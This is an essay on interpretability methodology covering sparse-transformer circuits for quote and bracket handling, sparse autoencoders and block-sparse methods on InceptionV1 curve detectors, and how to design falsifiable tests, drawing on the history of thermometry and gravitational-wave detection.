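Researchers have now checked the response, computation and use of early units in the same circuit of a language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has very few connections.

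In one task, a model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this starts in the earliest MLP layer, where one neuron is positive on both single and double opening quotes, and a second is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. Gao and colleagues call the first neuron the quote detector and the second the quote-type classifier.

The quote detector's signal determines which earlier token an attention head in a much later layer attends to, and the head copies the quote-type classifier's signal from that token. The final position therefore receives a positive number for a double quote and a negative number for a single quote, and the model predicts the matching mark.

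Both neurons would look like quote detectors on code that contains only double quotes. Their responses differ on single quotes, and their outgoing weights show that the network uses one neuron to find the right place and the other to determine what to write there. A description of their top-activating examples could easily have missed both differences.

To find the circuit, Gao and colleagues froze parts of the model at their average activation over the training data and searched for the smallest set of unfrozen parts that could still do the task. Across their 20 tasks, the usual target was a loss of 0.15, or roughly 86% probability on the right answer. For closing strings, 12 nodes and the 9 weights connecting them are enough to do the task almost perfectly. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

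They also ran the reverse experiment, ablating only the nodes in a circuit, and performance on the tasks fell severely. If a model had two complete copies of a circuit, either copy would pass the first test, but removing one would do little damage in the second. Severe damage is therefore good evidence that no intact backup exists.

The evidence for this use is much stronger than ablating one neuron would provide, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is a lenient test. Frozen nodes can't interfere with the circuit, as they might when they vary in normal operation. A stricter test would replace the value of each node outside the circuit with its values on other, randomly chosen text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass in early experiments.

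The circuit also doesn't show that closing strings is all these neurons do. The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data and others did not.

One simplification in their account also holds less well outside the task. They describe the attention head's query as constant, meaning that attention from the final token always selects for an opening quote in the same way. Forcing the query to be constant across the training data raised the average prediction error by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output. They consider the first figure small, but it is about 18% of the second, so changes in the query probably have some effect that the account omits.

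With so few connections, it should at least be feasible to search the rest of the network for other functions. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens, so if no attention output reaches the two neurons, a researcher could list their responses to every token, as with Pythia's first-layer neurons.

### Predicting a mistake

Gao and colleagues also found a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested, and used it to predict errors. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold to detect a nested list. If this is right, a long list should dilute the signal. With two open brackets among 10 tokens the average is 0.2, but among 40 tokens it is 0.05, which could fall below the threshold. The full, unpruned model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. It also closed a flat list as if it were nested when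 a comment earlier in the code contained unmatched brackets.

This is better evidence of use than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage can lower accuracy, but few wrong explanations would predict these particular mistakes. The experiment could have shown that Gao and colleagues were wrong.

The same circuit shows that a layer can have a large ablation effect while mostly amplifying an earlier layer's signal. An attention layer after the one that counts brackets writes to the same channel of the residual stream. Setting its contribution there to zero raised the prediction error by 0.004 per token, but replacing that contribution with a scaled copy of the earlier layer's output raised the error by only 0.0007.

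### How far do results from sparse models carry over?

Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day interpreting the circuit for each of three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Even among these, the bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the quote circuit: its 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other parts that add 1,217 more. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

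The long-list attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, which Gao and colleagues call dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero. This makes it plausible that dense models count brackets in a similar way, although another mechanism that averages over the text could fail on the same inputs.

Gao and colleagues made a more direct comparison using "bridges", which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one. They trained a four-layer sparse model and its bridges together to match an existing four-layer dense model. They then gave the models code with a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for single quotes, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

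The quote result is good evidence that the dense model represents the type of quote in a form that later layers use. It doesn't show that two neurons in the dense model do the same jobs as the two in the sparse circuit. The bridge translates one channel of the sparse model into a change spread across the dense model's activations, so the edit could succeed even if no single dense unit classifies quote type.

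*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights can be explained in sparse models and in Pythia-70M, the dense model that contains the "prime factors" neuron. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, but this was not true of dense models. To test how a neuron in Pythia-70M is used, researchers would therefore probably have to intervene on groups of units, because they can't expect to learn its use from a few outgoing weights.

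## What should happen when a new method disagrees with the accepted label?

Researchers sometimes treat a label as the right answer in a test and then revise the label because of the result. This has happened twice with InceptionV1's curve detectors. Gorton used them in 2024 to study sparse autoencoders, and Fel and colleagues used them in June 2026 to study a newer method. In both studies, the new method partly disagreed with the accepted description, and the researchers decided that the description needed correcting.

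### New detectors in the gaps

Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers and tested how the directions they learned responded to the 2020 team's drawn curves. In mixed3b, some directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded most to orientations between the neurons' peaks, and Gorton counted these directions as curve detectors that earlier researchers had missed. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, cites the finding as a success of the method and applies similar autoencoders to later layers.

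The new directions show that the layer carries information about curves in the gaps, but whether the network has separate detectors for them is less clear. Suppose one neuron peaks at 0 degrees and its neighbor at 60, and each neuron's response falls off as the cosine of the angle from its peak. The two responses add up to 1.5 at 0 degrees, 1.73 at 30 and 1.5 at 60. An autoencoder that adds the two responses and subtracts a threshold of 1.5 has a detector that fires only between the two peaks, even though the network contains only the original two neurons.

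Adding such directions also lowers an autoencoder's training loss. Suppose a layer represents orientation as a point on a circle, and the autoencoder can use only one direction to approximate each point. The table gives the largest share of a point's squared length that this approximation misses.

| Evenly spaced directions | Largest angle to the nearest direction | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
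| 4 | 45° | 50% |
| 8 | 22.5° | 15% |
| 16 | 11.25° | 4% |

No orientation on this circle of orientations is special, but adding directions always reduces the error. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that autoencoders trained on a toy circle can lower their loss slightly by "tiling" it with more directions, though this may leave them less able to learn rarer features. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.) An autoencoder would therefore probably fill the gaps between curve detectors whether or not the network has separate detectors there.

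### A suspected failure

The neuron mixed3b/n/359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and earlier researchers had suspected it was polysemantic. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into three directions. Two responded to one orientation each, as Gorton expected, but the third was another double curve detector.

Gorton suspected that the third direction was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total strength of the active directions. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve direction fell, and the maximum activations of the two single curve directions grew.

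This fits Gorton's suspicion, but we would expect the same result if the network did represent something common to both curves. Suppose it represents each curve as the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a perpendicular vector of length 4 that depends on the orientation. An autoencoder with a separate direction for the shared part has a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while one with a single direction for each complete sum has a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so weighting the penalty more heavily favors dropping the shared direction even though the network has one.

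A better test would remove the shared direction from the layer's activations and measure the effect on later units. If some later units respond to both curves and depend on that direction, dismissing the direction as a failure would be a mistake.

Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have defended the general pattern systematically. But Gorton treats directions that matched known neurons as support for the method, directions in the gaps as discoveries, and the double curve direction as a suspected error. These judgments may all be right, but someone who already believed in single curve detectors would have made the same ones.

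### One loop instead of many detectors

A sparse autoencoder represents a property by a single direction and a strength, which suits something that is simply more or less present. A curve's orientation is more like a position on a dial, so Fel and colleagues' method, the block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks. For each input, it keeps only the few blocks with the largest total activation active, but each of these can use all of its directions, with positive or negative strengths.

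In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues conclude that the curve neurons and the autoencoder's directions are both fragments of one continuous manifold. They attribute the autoencoder's many directions to the method rather than the network.

To see how the block represents orientation, they rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees and recorded the block's output at each angle θ. The output traces a closed loop, which they split into Fourier harmonics:

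m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (aω cos ωθ + bω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here m₀ is the average output, and aω and bω are fixed vectors. The first harmonic goes around once per rotation of the curve, so it gives each orientation a different value. The second goes around twice, so it gives the same value to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three harmonics account for about 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's output.

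A Fourier decomposition can describe any loop, including one distorted by noise, so Fel and colleagues ran a null test. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The table shows each harmonic's share of the variance. The last column, which is not from their paper, describes a hypothetical ring of ordinary curve detectors. Each detector's response falls in a straight line from its peak to zero at 60 degrees on either side.

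| Harmonic | Network's own response to curves | Block's output | First harmonic plus noise | Invented ring of detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 55.4% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% | 1.9% |

The null test rules out noise as the source of the higher harmonics, but it doesn't rule out separate detectors. For the invented ring, the share of harmonic ω is proportional to (sin x / x)⁴, where x = ωπ/6. The ring's second harmonic is therefore considerably larger than the block's, and its third is about the same size as the block's third. These shares don't depend on the number of detectors in the ring, because each detector is a rotated copy of the others.

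Any set of detectors with smooth, overlapping responses will trace a continuous loop as the curve rotates, so "ten curve detectors" and "one curve manifold" can both accurately describe the same activations. The block also distorts the loop somewhat, since it gives the first harmonic a larger share than the network does.

The artifact explanation applies more to autoencoder directions than to neurons. The autoencoder's directions come from a separate model with its own sparsity penalty, and a different penalty would produce different directions. The neurons are part of InceptionV1, and the next layer's weights attach to them individually. If the neurons divide orientation into pieces, that is a property of the network, even if the pieces aren't the best way for a person to describe it.

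One way to choose between two accurate descriptions is to prefer the shorter. Listing which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, listing the 32 active directions individually from all 16,384 takes about 330 bits. Fel and colleagues made a fuller comparison on DINOv3, a newer vision model, in which they also counted the bits needed for the strengths, the remaining error and the list of directions itself. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, usually with two to four dimensions per block.

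That is a good reason to use blocks when describing DINOv3, but a shorter description isn't necessarily closer to how later layers use the activations. Researchers could test at least one of the manifold account's claims about use in InceptionV1. Some curve units respond the same way to a curve and its upside-down copy, and Fel and colleagues propose that these units read the second harmonic. If so, removing that harmonic from the layer they read should disrupt these units much more than units that distinguish the two curves. Fel and colleagues describe their InceptionV1 analysis as purely statistical and did not run this kind of intervention.

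### A test with known answers

Fel and colleagues also tested their method on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They created 128 factors, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point was the sum of four randomly chosen factors. They measured how much of each factor's contribution a single block could reconstruct, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

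The three versions of the block method scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A calculation given the true factors scored 0.99, and a sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53. Two competing methods that also group directions scored 0.71 and 0.38.

Researchers could not explain away a poor score on the synthetic test by revising the labels, so the test is more informative about the method than the curve neurons are. However, its scoring rule favors blocks. For each factor, Fel and colleagues counted only as many autoencoder directions as the factor has dimensions. If an autoencoder covers a circle with eight directions, only the best two count, even if all eight together reconstruct the circle well. The low score therefore shows that the autoencoder scatters a factor across many directions, not that it loses the information.

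The data also match the block method's assumptions, because Fel and colleagues generated them as sums of low-dimensional shapes. The test shows that the method finds such shapes when they exist, but not whether it also finds them when they don't. Researchers could check this by generating data from separate detectors that have nothing in common except that they often fire together. A 16-dimensional block has room for all of them, and the method favors using fewer active blocks. If the method put them in one block, a single block for InceptionV1's curves would be much weaker evidence that the curves belong together.

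### Could either method have failed?

Researchers count a method's agreement with the curve detector labels as evidence for the method, but when it disagrees, they may decide that it has improved on the labels. If they always reason this way, no comparison with the labels can count against the method.

If researchers count both agreement and disagreement with the accepted label as successes, every method succeeds, and the comparison can't help them judge whether a new method is sound. Suppose a sound method agrees with the label 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. Agreement then doubles the odds that the method is sound (0.8/0.4), and disagreement divides them by three (0.2/0.6).

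Refusing ever to revise a label would also be a mistake. The 2020 team described the detectors as covering every orientation, but its own drawings showed gaps, so a method that reproduced the label perfectly would have reproduced that error.

The best reply to this dilemma is that any account of these neurons has to fit their responses to drawn curves. Gorton used drawn curves, as did Fel and colleagues, and neither study overturned the finding that particular neurons respond to arcs at particular angles. Both studies revised how many separate things those neurons are thought to represent. The manifold account may also explain some older observations, such as the smooth overlap between neighboring detectors and the units that don't distinguish a curve from its upside-down copy. A correction that keeps the old measurements and explains more of them does more than protect a method.

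This is a good reply to questions about responses. Tests with drawn curves could have given evidence against either method, as the table shows. But they can't distinguish separate detectors from a manifold when both predict the same responses.

| Method | Result that would have counted against it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | No directions match the known detectors | Gorton found close matches |
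| Sparse autoencoder | The directions in the gaps move when the autoencoder is retrained at another size | Gorton did not report this test |
| Block method | The block falls silent at some orientations | It stayed active at all of them |
| Block method | The higher harmonics are no stronger than in the noise test | They were over 300 times stronger |
| Block method | Removing the second harmonic has no special effect on units said to read it | Fel and colleagues did not report this test |

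Fel and colleagues also predict that blocks in deeper layers will combine a boundary's curvature with its position on an object, as cells in a later visual area of the primate brain do. If the prediction fails, that could count against their account. The result would be harder to explain away because no accepted label for InceptionV1 already describes this combination.

### The experimenter's regress

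Physicists faced a similar problem in the first searches for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them around 1970, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell whose detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector.

The sociologist Harry Collins had been studying these physicists since 1972. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016), he recalls describing the problem in a 1975 paper and later naming it the experimenter's regress. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017), Perovic summarizes Collins's conclusion that calibration alone can't validate the results, and that an agreement essentially external to the experiments finally ends the circle. Collins doesn't conclude that Weber's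 critics were irrational or that replication is impossible, and on a Cardiff University web page he objects to critics who read him that way.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration often gives physicists an independent reason to trust an instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light by wavelength. Before using it on an unknown substance, a physicist can check whether it reproduces the Balmer series, a well-known set of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. If it doesn't, the physicist has good reason to doubt the spectrometer.

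Researchers can check an instrument against hydrogen's Balmer series because they would blame a mismatch on the instrument, not on the accepted account of hydrogen. Those who call the curve detectors' function "known in advance" are using it in the same way. But if they are prepared to revise the label whenever a promising method disagrees with it, the curve detectors are more like gravitational waves in 1975, when there was no established detection to check an instrument against. Either approach is reasonable, but researchers can't switch between them depending on whether the method agrees with the label.

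Another difficulty with calibration is that physicists can use a substitute signal to predict how a detector will respond to a real one only if the two signals are alike in the relevant ways. Likewise, synthetic manifolds can calibrate the block method for InceptionV1 only if the network's activations resemble them, and Fel and colleagues were partly trying to find out whether they do.

The encyclopedia also describes a check that interpretability researchers could use more often, confirming that an instrument shows an artifact they know will be there. When experimenters had to put a sample in an oil paste or in solution before measuring its spectrum, they expected to see the spectrum of the oil or solvent too. Similarly, researchers could train an autoencoder on a plain circle, record how it tiles the circle, and look for that pattern in the directions an autoencoder finds in a real network.

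### How thermometers escaped the circle

The history of the thermometer shows that people can improve a standard without starting from a perfect one. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how scientists tested thermometers without relying on thermometers. A set of NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduces readings from three thermometers, each filled with a different liquid. All three agree at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers used those points to mark the scales.

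| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed, scientists couldn't look up the true temperature, but they could still find defects in some of the liquids without knowing which one was right. Water, for example, shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4°C and then expands, so a water thermometer gives the same reading at two different temperatures.

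In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers by a similar principle. He compared instruments of the same type that differed in supposedly irrelevant details, such as the kind of glass. If they disagreed, that type could not be a good standard. Air thermometers agreed most closely. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Chang regards this consistency as a minimal condition for measurement, not as final proof that air thermometers are correct.

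Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists use a standard they know to be imperfect to build better instruments, then use those instruments to correct the standard. The process is circular in a sense, but it still rules out some candidates. A good correction also has to preserve most of what the old standard got right, so a new thermometer still had to give a higher reading for steam than for ice.

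Researchers could apply Regnault's test to the two studies without deciding which account of curves is right. They could train several autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights and number of directions. If the detectors in the gaps always appear at the same orientations, they probably reflect something in the network. If an autoencoder with twice as many directions yields twice as many detectors at new angles, the number of detectors depends on the autoencoder.

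The block method needs the same scrutiny. Fel and colleagues varied the size of the blocks they trained on DINOv3 and measured how many dimensions each block used. Blocks with 16 dimensions used about three by one measure and about ten by another, which gives more weight to the weaker dimensions. Neither measure is wrong, since they capture slightly different things, but the claim that DINOv3 concepts have about three dimensions depends on which one a researcher chooses.

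Passing such a test wouldn't prove a method right, since all the versions could share an error. The test would still be useful, because the method could fail it and nobody could fix the failure by changing the label.

The work on curves looks a little like epistemic iteration. The 2020 drawings revealed gaps, Gorton looked for directions that filled them, and Gorton's later paper with Michaud and McGrath gave a reason to doubt that such directions are separate detectors. The manifold account is a further revision. For the process to continue, researchers need to test that account with something other than the data that suggested it.

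### Designing a test that can fail

A researcher can use the curve detectors either to test a method or to learn more about the detectors. Someone who wants to do both should wait until the test is over before revising any labels. A revised label should count in favor of the method that suggested it only if the label holds up on new data, preferably in another network.

Researchers could run the test on a new copy of InceptionV1 trained from different random weights, because the original's curve detectors are too well known for it to be a good choice. One team would measure how every unit in a layer responds to drawn edges, curves, angles, gratings and smooth gradients, and keep the results sealed. A second team would apply the new method and submit its predictions before seeing those results.

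Both teams would agree in advance on what counts as failure. For example, the method might have to predict the preferred orientation of at least 18 out of 20 curve units to within 15 degrees. A random guess would be that close for about one unit in 12. They would also run the method on random directions. If it described more than a few of them as curve detectors, it would fail even if it did well on the real units.

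The sealed record should list the evidence each claim depends on. Drawings are enough to measure a unit's preferred orientation, but not to show that the unit has no second function or that later layers use it to find outlines. If a label describing how later layers use a unit comes only from visualizations of units in those layers, a new visualization method shouldn't get credit for matching it.

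The test should also include units that nobody has been able to name, since the units people can name are an unrepresentative sample. A method can still be scored on an unnamed unit by how well the second team predicts which of two drawings will activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time, and a good description should do much better. Gorton's uncategorized second-layer neuron would be a suitable case.

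Analysis choices can also make a method look better than it is. Fel and colleagues used rendered 3D models to look for blocks that respond to lighting. They ranked the blocks by how closely each followed the sun's position across twelve 3D models, then showed that the top block follows the measured brightness. Using a renderer is a strength because it provides an independent right answer. But the best of many candidates will usually look good on the data used to choose it. Choosing the block on six of the 3D models and testing it on the other six would avoid this problem.

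Researchers also need to examine agreements as carefully as disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors once their result matched their theory's predicted value of 1. Later experimenters repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value. Gorton sensibly trained extra autoencoders because one direction looked wrong, but a direction that looks right can also depend on the penalty. A fair rule would be to recheck equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, using a measurement both teams chose beforehand.

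### Guessing before looking

People are likely to see what they expect to see, so the interpretation should be blind where possible. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this in case studies on a language model. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate an MLP layer while keeping only a few of its own features active at a time. For each case study, the researchers picked a transcoder feature at random, guessed its meaning without seeing the text that activated it, and looked at the top-activating examples only afterward.

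They could make a guess because a transcoder simplifies the connections between layers. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed number, which they can calculate from the transcoders' weights. They can also calculate how much each token in the vocabulary contributes directly to a feature. For one feature in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish, so a researcher can predict that the feature fires on such names before reading any text that contains them.

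Researchers who guess before seeing the examples can't fit the guess to a pattern they find there. A guess about Polish surnames would clearly be wrong if the examples were about cooking. Choosing features at random also prevents researchers from reporting only the ones that make sense. But the check uses only examples with strong activations, so a correct guess leaves weaker responses untested.

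Dunefsky and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, this time without knowing which method had produced each feature. They mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random sparse autoencoder features from the same layer of Pythia-410M and looked at each feature's top-activating examples. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

Blinding kept the raters from favoring the transcoder, and a difference of three features is well within what chance would produce. But the comparison is little help in judging whether either figure is high, because the shuffled pile included no random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons, so we can't tell how many of the 41 patterns the raters would have found anyway.

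Both kinds of blinding would work for curves. A researcher could receive the weights of unnamed units and directions, shuffled together with random directions, and sketch the shape that should activate each one most. Another researcher would then draw those shapes, run them through the network, and compare each unit or direction's response to its own shape with its responses to the shapes sketched for the others.
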